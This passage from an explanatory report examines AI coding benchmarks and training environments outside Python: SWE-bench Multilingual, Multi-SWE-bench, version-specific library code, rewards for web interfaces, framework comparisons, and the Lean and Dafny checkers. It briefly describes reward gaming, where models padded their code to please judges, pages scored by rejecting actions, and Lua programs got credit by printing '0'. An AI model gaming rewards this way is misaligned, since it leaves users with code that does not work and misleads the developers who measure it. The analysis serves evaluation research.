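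The tasks are mostly small. In the tasks from Gin, a Go framework for web services, the median issue is 158 words long and the median fix changes two lines. Typically, one test must start passing and seven must keep passing.

### Why checking costs more outside Python

Kabir read each project's contributor guidelines and the files that control its automated builds to learn how to build it and run its tests. About 30% of the candidate repositories dropped out at this stage because they wouldn't build on a local machine or took too long to build or test. The benchmark therefore covers only projects that are fairly easy to build and test. Companies that build training environments face the same obstacle and have an incentive to skip the same projects.

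*Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark of this kind from ByteDance, combines the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified with 1,632 new ones in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The team spent about a year producing the new tasks. They made a container for every pull request, and when a build failed, they searched the error log for missing or conflicting software. If they couldn't repair the build, they dropped the pull request.

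They then ran each project's full test suite on the old code, on the old code with the new tests, and on the code with both the new tests and the fix. They kept pull requests in which the fix made new tests pass without breaking others.

Even working out which tests passed is harder in some languages. The grading software has to find each test's result in the test run's output. In Python, a test for a missing function usually fails on its own while the others run normally. In a compiled language, the same test can stop the whole test program from compiling, so the output contains no results. Zan and colleagues therefore recorded each test as passed, failed, skipped or missing.

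By their counts, in the average task from fmt, a C++ library for formatting text, about nine tests went from missing to passing and almost none went from failing to passing. No tests in the Python tasks went from missing to passing. A grader that recognized only passes and failures would therefore work well for Python but have almost nothing to check in fmt.

Slow builds are a bigger problem for training than for testing, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts. *Agnostics* used about 172,000 attempts for each language. If building a project and running its tests took five minutes, checking them all would take about 14,300 hours of machine time. At six seconds each, it would take fewer than 300. Developers can finish sooner by spreading the work over many machines, but they still have to pay for the machine time.

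### The 2025 baseline and its margins of error

Kabir tested one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a harness called SWE-agent and a spending limit of $2.50. It solved 43% of the multilingual tasks, compared with 63% on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows its results by language. The margins are approximate 95% margins of error, from the formula

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks.

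| Language | Solved | Score (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 25 of 43 | 58.1 | ±14.7 |
| Java | 23 of 43 | 53.5 | ±14.9 |
| PHP | 21 of 43 | 48.8 | ±14.9 |
| Ruby | 19 of 44 | 43.2 | ±14.6 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 15 of 43 | 34.9 | ±14.2 |
| Go | 13 of 42 | 31.0 | ±14.0 |
| C and C++ | 12 of 42 | 28.6 | ±13.7 |

Most of the ranking is too uncertain to interpret. Rust beats Java by two tasks. Its lead over C and C++ is almost 30 points, with a margin of error of about 20, so that lead is probably real. But picking the highest and lowest of seven scores exaggerates the difference. A standard chi-squared test suggests that chance would produce a spread this wide about 3% of the time if the model were equally good in all the languages.

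Even that calculation treats the tasks as independent, although many come from the same project. When a language has so few projects, its score depends partly on which ones are included. A third of the Go tasks come from Caddy, a web server, and the model solved only two of those 14. Without Caddy, its Go score would be 39%. It solved all five tasks from Nushell, a command-line program written in Rust, and none of the five from Babel, a JavaScript compiler.

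The data hypothesis would not predict this order. JavaScript has far more public code than Rust, and StarCoder2-15B's training data included 16 times as much JavaScript as Rust. Yet the model did 23 points better in Rust, with a margin of error of about 20 points.

The 20-point deficit against SWE-bench Verified is more certain, with a margin of error of about seven points. But the Python tasks are different and may be easier. Kabir had no human ratings of difficulty and used the length of the correct fix instead. Length didn't explain the differences between languages, since the Rust fixes were longer on average than the others.

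### Why Rust came first in one test and not in the other

Zan and colleagues tested the same model with adapted versions of SWE-agent and OpenHands, another harness. The table compares the scores, in per cent.

| Language | SWE-bench Multilingual (SWE-agent) | Multi-SWE-bench (SWE-agent) | Multi-SWE-bench (OpenHands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 53.5 | 23.4 | 21.9 |
| Rust | 58.1 | 6.7 | 15.9 |
| Go | 31.0 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
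| JavaScript | 34.9 (with TypeScript) | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| TypeScript | (see JavaScript) | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| C | 28.6 (with C++) | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| C++ | (see C) | 11.6 | 14.7 |

On Multi-SWE-bench, Rust scores far below Java and no longer has its large lead over C and C++. With SWE-agent, it scores below both, though by less than the margin of error.

The choice of tasks can reverse the ranking of two languages even if a model is equally good at both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 70% of small fixes and 10% of large ones in both Rust and Java. If 80% of the Rust tasks are small but only 20% of the Java tasks are, the model will score 58% in Rust and 22% in Java, and swapping those proportions would swap the scores.

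The Rust tasks in the two benchmarks differ greatly in size. In SWE-bench Multilingual, 95% of the fixes across all languages change no more than about 110 lines. The average Rust fix in Multi-SWE-bench changes about 270, although a few very large fixes raise that average. When selecting tasks for SWE-bench Multilingual, Kabir also rejected issues with vague descriptions and pull requests that dealt with several issues at once, which favours short, self-contained fixes.

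The projects differ too. More than half of the Rust tasks in Multi-SWE-bench come from clap, a library that interprets the options users type after a command. SWE-bench Multilingual has no tasks from clap. Some other languages in Multi-SWE-bench depend even more on a single project. GitHub's command-line tool supplies 397 of the 428 Go tasks, and Material UI, a collection of ready-made parts for web pages, supplies 174 of the 224 TypeScript tasks. The average Material UI fix changes 12 files.

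#### How much of the gap is difficulty?

Multi-SWE-bench includes human ratings of difficulty, which Kabir lacked. Annotators estimated how long each fix would take a programmer, and the team classed fixes of up to 15 minutes as easy, up to an hour as medium, and anything longer as hard. 9% of the Python tasks are hard, compared with 20% in Rust and 68% in JavaScript.

We can use these ratings to estimate how Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored in Python if the Python tasks had been as hard as those in other languages. With OpenHands, it solved 71.7% of the easy Python tasks, 44.8% of the medium ones and 11.1% of the hard ones, or 52.2% overall. At the same success rates, it would have solved about 23% of the Python tasks if they had the same mix of difficulties as the JavaScript tasks. Difficulty could therefore account for more than half of the 47-point gap between Python and JavaScript.

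Task difficulty explains much less of the gap between Rust and Python. If the Python tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the Rust tasks, the model would still solve about 46% of them, but it solved only 15.9% of the Rust tasks. Even among easy tasks, it solved 21% in Rust and 72% in Python.

The difficulty ratings may not mean quite the same thing in every language. The average easy Python fix changes five lines, while the average easy Rust fix changes 319. Zan and colleagues explain that the large, easy fixes are mostly repetitive. A programmer may find repetitive edits easy, but an agent can still fail the task if it misses one of the places that needs changing.

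The researchers also conclude that agents are better at fixing bugs than at adding features. They cite SWE-agent's Java results of 17.97% for bug fixes, 3.91% for new features and 1.56% for improvements to existing features. But these figures add up to the model's total Java score of 23.44%, so they must be shares of all the Java tasks. Bug fixes could have the largest share simply because more of the tasks are bug fixes.

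#### Harnesses built for Python

The harness can change a score as much as the language does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 25 of the 224 TypeScript tasks with SWE-agent but only 5 with OpenHands. In Rust, it did more than twice as well with OpenHands as with SWE-agent. On the 500 Python tasks, it scored 45.8% with the adapted SWE-agent, while Kabir reports 63% for the same model and tasks.

Zan and colleagues started with three harnesses designed for Python and had to fix faults that Python rarely exposes. OpenHands sometimes converted tabs to spaces when it recorded an agent's changes, which made the changes impossible to apply. This mattered especially in Go, where programmers indent with tabs. Building a C or C++ project leaves compiled files behind, which could end up among the agent's changes unless the harness ignored them. Some commands also crashed or never finished.

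The third harness, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of steps. The original version produces several candidate fixes and uses tests to choose between them. Zan and colleagues removed the testing step from their version because such tests were cumbersome to set up across languages. The difficulty of checking fixes therefore affected the agents' work as well as the researchers' grading.

Kabir compared SWE-agent's actions in successful and failed attempts, found them very similar, and inferred that the model was the limiting factor. The TypeScript results suggest otherwise. Kabir's comparison covered one harness, so it can't show how the same model would do with another.

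Zan and colleagues partly blame the weak results in C and C++ on limited training exposure to low-level features such as memory management. They didn't measure this. An overall shortage of code can't be the reason, because The Stack v2 contains more C++ than Python. The results are easier to explain by the harder tasks and by harnesses that suit Python better, though neither accounts for the whole gap in Rust.

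### Scores in 2026

The best models now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Multilingual. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a page that collects published scores, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 89.5% in July 2026 and its Claude Fable 5.2 at 96.6% in November. Both scores are averages over five trials and come from system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about its new models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash scores 81.0% in the company's own test.

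The gap with Python has also nearly closed, at least for Anthropic's models. According to a summary of the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the website jc-aiwiki, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 92.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual. This 3.3-point difference is within the margin of error for benchmarks of these sizes. In 2025, the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20 points.

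These scores aren't fully comparable with Kabir's, because Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, while Kabir ran a much older model with a $2.50 spending limit. LLM Reference says Anthropic didn't name the harness it used. Some of the rise from 43% to 96.6% may come from better harnesses and larger budgets, which help users but don't reflect better knowledge of Rust or PHP in the model.

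A model can also score 96.6% overall and still be weak in one language. That score implies about ten failures in 300 tasks. If all ten were in Rust, the model would have solved only about 77% of the Rust tasks.

### Contamination and faulty tests

All the tasks come from public repositories, so the correct fixes are public too, and most date from 2024 or earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, so its training data could include many of these fixes, even if nobody intended that.

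The 2025 results show no clear sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied heavily on memory. It solved 42% of the tasks from 2021 or earlier, 46% of those from 2024 and 44% (seven of 16) of those from 2025, the year of its release. If it had relied heavily on memory, it should have done worse on the newest tasks. But 16 tasks are too few to settle the matter, and a result for one old model is weak evidence about newer ones with later training data.

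Public answers don't guarantee a high score either. In entries from October 2026, LLM Reference lists two IBM models at 41.9% and 30.8%. These models may be too small to remember many fixes, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models.

To reduce contamination, Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) uses code that model developers are unlikely to have trained on. Some tasks come from the private code of start-ups. Others come from public projects whose licences place strict conditions on reuse, because Scale expected developers to leave this code out of their training data. The average fix changes 107 lines in four files, about as much as the largest 5% of fixes in SWE-bench Multilingual.

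At the launch in September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 23.3%, although the top models already scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5's score fell to 14.9% on the private code, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. Contamination in the public tasks could explain some of those drops, but commercial software may also be harder to repair.

By June 2026, according to jc-aiwiki, Mythos 5 had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which is designed to limit memorization. This large gain, alongside its near-perfect score on the older tasks, makes it more likely that much of the progress is real, although the public part of SWE-Bench Pro has also been online since 2025.

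#### Tests that accept or reject the wrong programs

A test can be too strict and reject a valid fix, for example by requiring a particular error message, or too lenient and accept a fix that handles only the case in the issue. Kabir inspected the tasks to try to exclude overly strict tests. Leniency is harder to rule out because in most of the projects, the median task has only one test that must start passing. For Caddy, the median number of tests that must keep passing is zero, so an agent could often break another part of the server without failing the task.

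Multi-SWE-bench had annotators rate how well each candidate task's tests covered the issue, on a scale from 0 to 3, and kept only tasks rated 2 or 3. Among candidates with no other serious flaw, about 28% had inadequate tests by this standard, ranging from 10% in Java to 39% in JavaScript.

Overly strict tests should also limit how high a model can legitimately score. If SWE-bench Multilingual had 30 tasks whose tests rejected most valid fixes, a model would struggle to score much above 90% without guessing what the tests required or having memorized the published fixes. A score of 96.6% therefore suggests that either very few of the tests are too strict or the model has memorized some of the answers.

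Code that passes the tests may also not be code that a project would want to keep. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, measures both correctness and quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also accounts for design preferences and a code-quality judge's verdict. GPT-5.5 has the higher basic rate, 56.8% against 46.5% for Fable 5, but its tasteful rate is only 15.9%, against 29.1% for Fable 5. These measurements fit Karpathy's impression, drawn from his own experience, that models have improved more at what tests measure than at elegance.

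Models are also well short of solving other coding tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, the highest scores in its comparison. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the failures are concentrated in particular languages.

### Training environments beyond Python

Zan and colleagues released Multi-SWE-RL alongside their benchmark. It contains 4,723 reinforcement learning tasks from 76 repositories in the same seven languages. Each task comes with a container for building and testing an agent's changes. The team also published its software and instructions so that others could add more tasks.

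They skipped the manual checks for this set, so it took much less work to produce. If its tests are about as good as those of the unfiltered benchmark candidates, more than a quarter of its tasks have tests that don't adequately cover the issue. Reinforcement learning would then sometimes reward incomplete fixes or punish correct ones. Some of this noise may be tolerable, but the problem would be worse in JavaScript than in Java.

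Task difficulty is a second obstacle. With OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 2.2% of the TypeScript tasks in Multi-SWE-bench and 52% of the Python ones. If all the tasks in a language were equally hard, about one in six groups of eight attempts at a TypeScript task would include a success, compared with nearly every group for Python. A model with these success rates would learn far more from the Python tasks for the same number of attempts. A stronger model or easier TypeScript tasks would reduce the difference.

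Multi-SWE-RL shows that researchers can build many environments for languages other than Python, but the paper that introduced it doesn't include a model trained on them, so it has no measured gain to compare with the results of *Agnostics* in Fortran and Julia. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on Python tasks and another on an equal number of Rust tasks of matched difficulty, then compare both copies on new repositories in each language.

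The improvement in Anthropic's models can't replace such an experiment because it has several possible causes. The checking hypothesis would explain it if the company had trained the models in many non-Python environments. But the gains could also come from more or better code in pre-training, or from skills that transfer between languages, such as finding the right file and understanding a bug report. The Opus 5 system card describes the training data as a mix of public, private and synthetic material but doesn't break it down by programming language.

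### Tests as a guide while the agent works

A verifier can help an agent even if nobody used it in training. A strict compiler, for example, lowers a model's score when the model has only one attempt, but it can help an agent by reporting mistakes while there is still time to correct them. This could have contributed to Rust's high score in Kabir's test, but the low Rust scores in Multi-SWE-bench show that a strict compiler is not enough to ensure a high score.

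Zan and colleagues looked at individual attempts and found that agents often succeeded after first reproducing the bug, which means writing a small program that triggers it. The agent can rerun that program after each change to check whether the bug is gone. They saw this pattern in two C++ libraries, fmt and nlohmann/json, and in two Java libraries. In Catch2, another C++ project, an agent that failed to reproduce the bug also failed to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes fixed bugs by editing the code directly, without reproducing them first. These are selected cases, so they don't show how much reproduction raises the success rate.

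Rewriting a program in another language is unusually easy to check, because the old version still works. An agent can give both versions any input and compare what they do, and it can reuse tests that only examine the program's behaviour from outside without translating them. A rewrite can therefore be manageable even when the new language is less familiar to the model. In November 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 had helped to rewrite a software service from Python into Rust, and that the new version started about 26 times faster (Business Today, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The faster start doesn't show whether the two versions behave identically.

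## Frameworks, library versions and user interfaces

A model's ability also varies within a single language. Most Python programs rely on libraries, and a model can write syntactically correct Python that calls a library function that no longer exists. Libraries change after a model's training ends, and the training data mix code for many versions of each one. A company's internal framework usually isn't in public code collections, so a model has to learn it from the prompt or from the company's own files. The quality of web pages and phone apps is partly visual, and a verifier that compares text can't assess how they look.

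### How a model comes to write an outdated call

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, used to include scipy.histogram, a function that counts how many numbers fall into each of several ranges. SciPy's developers removed it from the library's main set of functions and told programmers to call numpy.histogram, from the related library NumPy, instead. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of a change that models have to follow. A model that learned the old call will write a program that crashes with the new version of SciPy.

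*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) records a similar mistake. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini for a violin plot, which shows how values are distributed, using version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library and with the smoothing scaled to 1.5. The model wrote a call ending in "bw=1.5", but Seaborn's developers had replaced the bw parameter with bw_method and bw_adjust in that version, and the program failed the test.

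Suppose the training data contains 1,000 programs that set the smoothing of a violin plot, and 900 of them use the old parameter, "bw=". The model predicts this code best by giving "bw=" a probability of about 90%. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely token, so it would write the old parameter every time. Naming the library version in the prompt should help, but Python programs usually import libraries without stating their versions, which tend to be in a separate file. The model therefore has few chances to learn which call belongs to which version.

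Old calls also survive in public code for years. Before removing a function, developers usually deprecate it, meaning they advise against using it. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replaced only 22% of their calls to deprecated functions. Some software therefore scans a model's code for deprecated calls as the model writes it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes a method that deletes everything from the deprecated call onwards, inserts the new call and has the model continue from there. This method slows the model down and can catch only changes that somebody has listed.

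### Scores on version-specific code

Misra and colleagues spent more than 350 hours writing 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries. Each prompt names a version, and they ran hidden tests on the model's code with that version installed. Most of the versions came out between 2021 and 2023, so most of the models had probably seen code for them in training, and the difficulty is writing code for the named version rather than another familiar one.

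The best models solved about half of the problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 51.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8%. Models generally did worst on newly added features (25% to 50% solved) and best on changes in how an existing function behaves (55% to 65%). The weak results on new features fit the data hypothesis, because programmers have had less time to publish code that uses them, although the researchers didn't count the examples.

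Contest scores barely predicted these results. Across the models that Misra and colleagues compared, the results had a correlation of only 0.13 with LiveCodeBench scores, but 0.68 with scores on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real projects. Both figures rest on a limited number of models, but they suggest that knowing Python's libraries and finding the right algorithm are fairly separate skills, even though both kinds of test use Python.

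VersiCode, an earlier benchmark, covers 300 libraries and 2,207 versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower on it than on standard coding tests. But Misra and colleagues note that VersiCode mainly compares a model's text with a reference answer, so it could mark a working program wrong for differing from the reference.

### What documentation and error messages add

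Misra and colleagues also gave models two kinds of help. In one experiment, search software added three pages of library documentation to each prompt. In another, the model could try again after seeing the error from a visible test that its program had failed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the hidden tests.

| Model | Prompt alone | With documentation | With error messages |
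|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |

The search software found only about half of the relevant pages, so better documentation might have helped more.

Error messages helped the smallest models most. GPT-4.1-nano rose from 33.8% to 67.7%, above the full-size GPT-4.1. Much of what these models lacked was probably specific details, such as parameter names, that an error message can supply. But some of the repairs worked only for the test the model had seen. After seeing the errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the visible tests on 75.9% of the problems, ten percentage points more than on the hidden tests.

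Running code also helped more than searching the web. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a search engine solved 41.7% of the problems, and 55.3% when it could also run its programs.

Ashik and colleagues tested 11 older or smaller models, including Code Llama and GPT-4o mini, on 270 changes that eight Python libraries made after December 2023. The models could hardly have seen these changes in training. When given only a short description of the change, the models tried to use the new function in 74.6% of their answers, and 42.6% of those ran, which suggests that slightly less than a third of all answers did both. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4%. Having the models reason about the documentation or review their own code added about 11 points.

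These results give a rough idea of how models would handle a company's private framework, since 97 of the changes were new functions. A private framework could be harder, because the model would have to learn how its many unfamiliar functions work together. But a coding agent could study the company's existing programs, which the models in this experiment couldn't do.

Both studies tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Current coding agents routinely run their programs and read the errors, so the scores with error messages probably reflect everyday use better than the scores without them.

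### How to reward an interface

A web page has no single right answer, so researchers combine several checks into one reward. *WebVibe* (2026), which trains a model to write React pages, uses the formula

*R* = *g* × (0.5*F* + 0.5*V*)

where *g* is 1 if the page is complete and appears in a browser without errors, and 0 otherwise. *F* is the share of automated checks that the page passes, such as whether a menu opens the right screen. *V* is a score between 0 and 1 from a vision-language model (a model that accepts images as well as text), which compares the page with reference pictures.

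A page that loads, passes six of eight checks and gets 0.6 for appearance therefore earns 0.675. A beautiful design that crashes earns nothing.

*WebCoder* (2026) describes a similar reward, but the automated part depends on the task. If the model has to copy an existing page, a program compares the two pages pixel by pixel. In one example, an attempt that stretched the page by about 18% got a pixel score of 0.659, compared with 0.920 for the best attempt, while the judge lowered its score for visual fidelity by only one step, from 1.0 to 0.75. If the model has to design a new page, there is no original for comparison, so the program can check only the page's structure, and the judge alone assesses its appearance.

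### UICoder and the shortage of SwiftUI examples

In *UICoder* (2024), researchers at Apple had already used automatic feedback to make up for scarce examples in SwiftUI, the company's framework for building app interfaces in Swift. Their starting model, StarCoderBeta, originally ranked last in their comparison, probably because its training data contained little Swift. They had the model write programs from descriptions, filtered the results with a compiler and a vision-language model, and trained the model on the programs that remained.

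After five rounds and nearly a million generated programs, the model beat every other downloadable model in the comparison by a large margin, on both automated measures and human preferences, and approached the performance of larger proprietary models. As with MultiPL-T, the method could add useful data only because automatic checks could remove the bad programs. The result shows that a model can improve at a framework with few public examples if someone makes the effort to generate and check more.

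### Reinforcement learning for websites

Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *WebGen-Agent*, trained small models to build whole websites from written requests. Their system works in rounds:

1. The coding model writes or edits the website's files.
2. The system installs the software that the site needs and starts it. If this fails, the model receives the error message and tries to fix the problem.
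3. A vision-language model scores a screenshot of the opening page and suggests improvements.
4. Once the page looks good enough, another agent clicks and types its way through the site to check the requested functions. This produces a second score and more suggestions.
5. The process stops when the site passes or after 20 rounds, and the system keeps the best version.

The researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 700 records of DeepSeek-V3 doing this work. They then trained the models with a version of GRPO on 500 website requests, with five attempts at each. Each round gets its own reward, the sum of its two scores, and is compared with all the other rounds in the group, so a good edit can earn credit even if a later one makes the site worse.

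The test consisted of 647 checks across 101 new requests, and a partly successful check counted as half. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 12.4% before training, 38.9% after fine-tuning and 45.4% after reinforcement learning. Before training, nearly a quarter of its checks failed because the website wouldn't run, and fine-tuning eliminated these failures. Qwen3-8B scored 34.1%, 38.6% and 43.4% at the same stages. Fine-tuning, which taught the models to copy a stronger one, thus added 26.5 points to the weaker model's score and 4.5 to the other's, while reinforcement learning added 6.5 and 4.8.

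Both scores were necessary, because neither reward alone did much better than fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 40.2% when rewarded only for screenshots and 40.4% when rewarded only for working functions.

The feedback also helped a model that had received no such training. With DeepSeek-V3 as the coding model, adding screenshots to the error messages raised the average appearance score from 3.0 to 3.6 but raised accuracy by less than a point. Adding the agent that tests the site raised accuracy by another 3.3 points and slightly lowered the appearance score.

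The accuracy gains from reinforcement learning may be somewhat inflated, because the vision-language model that supplied feedback in training also carried out the benchmark's functional checks. The coding model could have learned to produce output that this model tends to pass. A different model, GPT-4o, graded appearance, and that score also rose, from 3.4 to 3.7 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Lu and colleagues are also inconsistent about which model scores the functions in step 4. One passage says the coding model does, which would mean it grades its own work.

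### Where a judge is less reliable than a test

Judges can reward qualities that don't make a website better. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares three judges as rewards for training. Two of them assessed a page without using it, and models trained with these judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores.

The third judge was harder to exploit. It plans clicks and keystrokes, has a browser carry them out, and scores a recording of what happens. Models trained with it did better on held-out tasks, and the length of their code remained stable. When the researchers used this judge to choose training examples from groups of four attempts, a model's score in their human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. That rise is stronger evidence than a higher score from the judge would be.

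Other rewards have similar weaknesses. *WebUIProof* (2026) includes a small bonus for more complex components and interactive behaviour, which is meant to discourage pages that look acceptable but do nothing but could also encourage unnecessary code. The judging instructions in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allow a score of 90 or more when an action makes no progress, provided that the page responds clearly. This makes sense when a game correctly rejects an illegal move. But unless another part of the reward requires progress, a page could score well by rejecting every action, much as the Lua programs earned partial credit by printing "0".

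Even a judge that agrees with people on average can be unreliable in individual cases. The Qwen team had judges score pages from eight models on 671 tasks. The judges' ranking of the models correlated closely with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91), but "battle agreement" was only 34% to 41%. This is apparently the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the judge and people reached the same verdict. If so, it matters more for training than the ranking does, because GRPO compares individual attempts at the same task in small groups, where errors don't average out.

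Accurate judges are also expensive. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che et al., 2026) compared three Claude models as judges of web pages. Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human scores at 0.93 or higher, but each evaluation cost $4.66. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.02 per evaluation, and its correlations were between 0.76 and 0.81. *Agnostics* made about 172,000 attempts for each language. Judging that many with Opus would cost roughly $800,000, which is a practical reason to train on problems with cheap tests.

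Tests have their own faults, as the repository benchmarks showed, but a test of whether a button adds an item to a basket gives the same result each time and doesn't depend on taste. A judge is least trustworthy on qualities such as elegance and on behaviour it can't observe properly. Lei and colleagues say their judging agent can't keep up with fast games or precisely timed animations.

If checkable rewards decide what models are good at, models should be worse at making a site look good than at making it work. The evidence is mixed. In the main results of *WebCompass*, all ten models scored lowest on visual style when editing sites. But when building new ones, eight of the ten scored lower on making the requested features work than on design. The two scores use different criteria, so neither comparison is decisive.

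### The same page in different frameworks

Vue and Angular are rivals to React. *DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models could reproduce web pages from screenshots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code compiled in 95% of cases in React and 97% in Vue, but only 69% in Angular. The pages differed between frameworks, which could have affected these figures. But when models rebuilt the same pages in different frameworks, Angular still had the lowest compile rate, averaging 60% to 70%.

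Popularity doesn't explain why AI coding ability is lower in Angular than in Vue. Xiao and colleagues cite popularity figures of 39.5% for React, 17.1% for Angular and 15.4% for Vue. But popularity is an imperfect measure of how much public code exists, because companies may keep many Angular projects private.

Angular's syntax rules probably cause some of the failures. A programmer can insert a value into a page by putting square brackets around a property's name or double braces around the value. In an example from *MulFCoder* (2026), GPT-4o used both at once, which Angular doesn't allow. A compiler can catch this mistake, so developers could train a model to avoid it. The weakness may only mean that developers had done little training on Angular.

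Lei and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison with newer models. They chose 180 tasks, 60 each for building, editing and repairing pages, and had four models complete every task in React, in Vue and in plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript. The table shows scores out of 100 for building and editing. The building scores measure how well the requested features worked, and the editing scores measure how well both old and new features worked.

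| Model | New site: React | New site: Vue | New site: plain | Editing: React | Editing: Vue | Editing: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 71.7 | 49.1 | 38.3 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 60.2 | 40.1 | 43.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 47.3 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8 | 23.2 | 40.0 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 25.0 |

For new sites, the choice of framework made little difference to the two strongest models. With only 60 tasks, a gap of four or five points could easily be due to chance. In editing tasks, all four models did best with plain code, three of them by about 19 points or more. Lei and colleagues suggest that plain code offers fewer chances for error because it needs no build step or special syntax. They also suggest Vue is difficult because a single file combines page layout, program logic and styling, each with its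 own notation.

The data hypothesis could also explain the advantage of plain code, since HTML makes up more than a third of The Stack v2. But the editing tasks started from existing web pages, which someone presumably had to convert into React and Vue, and the conversion may have made the code harder to edit. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the models tested, which matters more when comparing Claude with the other models than when comparing one model's work in two frameworks.

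There is little controlled evidence on frameworks. *WebCompass* compares only two, and developers have since released newer versions of all the main model families it tested. It also covers only the visible part of websites, so it can't show whether models have similar preferences among frameworks for servers or phone apps. Neither study measured how much training data or reinforcement learning covered each framework, so they can't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

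### Which languages models choose

When a user doesn't specify a language, the model chooses one. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) describes an experiment in which models wrote the first code for speed-critical projects, which C, C++ or Rust would suit better than Python. Python was still the most used language in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project. Three models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured it in four projects out of five.

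Python has not historically been the most used language, so the amount of Python code may not fully explain this preference for Python. Its many tutorials and heavy use in post-training may contribute.

These choices could widen the gaps between languages. If models start more projects in Python, programmers will publish more Python, and later models will have more of it to train on. The same could happen with library versions if programmers publish outdated calls that a model wrote and later models learn from them. The effect is probably weaker in established projects, where the language is already fixed. The experiment measured only the models' choices, so it doesn't show how much they have changed the supply of public code.

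## Proof and hardware languages with strict checkers

Programmers have published much less code in Lean, Dafny, Verus and Verilog than in Python, so the data hypothesis predicts weak results in all four. But software can check programs in these languages much more thoroughly than a few tests could, so the checking hypothesis predicts strong results once developers train models against the checkers.

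### What the checkers prove

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs. The theorem is a formal statement, such as "for every natural number *n*, *n* + 0 = *n*", and the proof is code. When Lean compiles the file, it checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier theorems, many of them in a shared library called Mathlib. If a step fails, Lean reports the error and lists what remains to prove. If the proof compiles without placeholders or added assumptions, the statement holds for every *n*, and people can be confident of that without reading the proof.

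Dafny is a language for ordinary programs, with a built-in program verifier. The programmer writes a specification of what the program must guarantee, and the verifier tries to prove that the program meets it for every possible input. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate this with a search through an array. A similar program for lists looks like this:

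```
method FindFirst(list: seq<int>, target: int) returns (pos: nat)
  ensures pos <= |list|
  ensures pos < |list| ==> list[pos] == target
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> list[j] != target
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < |list| && list[pos] != target
    invariant pos <= |list|
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> list[j] != target
  {
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The program returns the position of a number in a list, counting from zero, or the length of the list if the number is absent. The three "ensures" lines are the specification, which requires that the result is at most the list's length, that the number is at the returned position if the result is less than the length, and that the number does not appear earlier in the list. The verifier turns these requirements into proof obligations, logical statements that must hold if the program is correct, and passes them to an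 automatic solver.

The list could have any length, so the solver can't check the loop by running it. Instead, the "invariant" lines state facts that must hold before and after every pass. Without the second invariant, the verifier would reject this program even though it is correct. Ma and colleagues say that writing such annotations is the main bottleneck in practice.

Verus checks Rust programs in a similar way, and Nagini does the same for Python. Both languages are common, but few programs in them come with formal specifications and proofs.

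### Correct proofs of weak specifications

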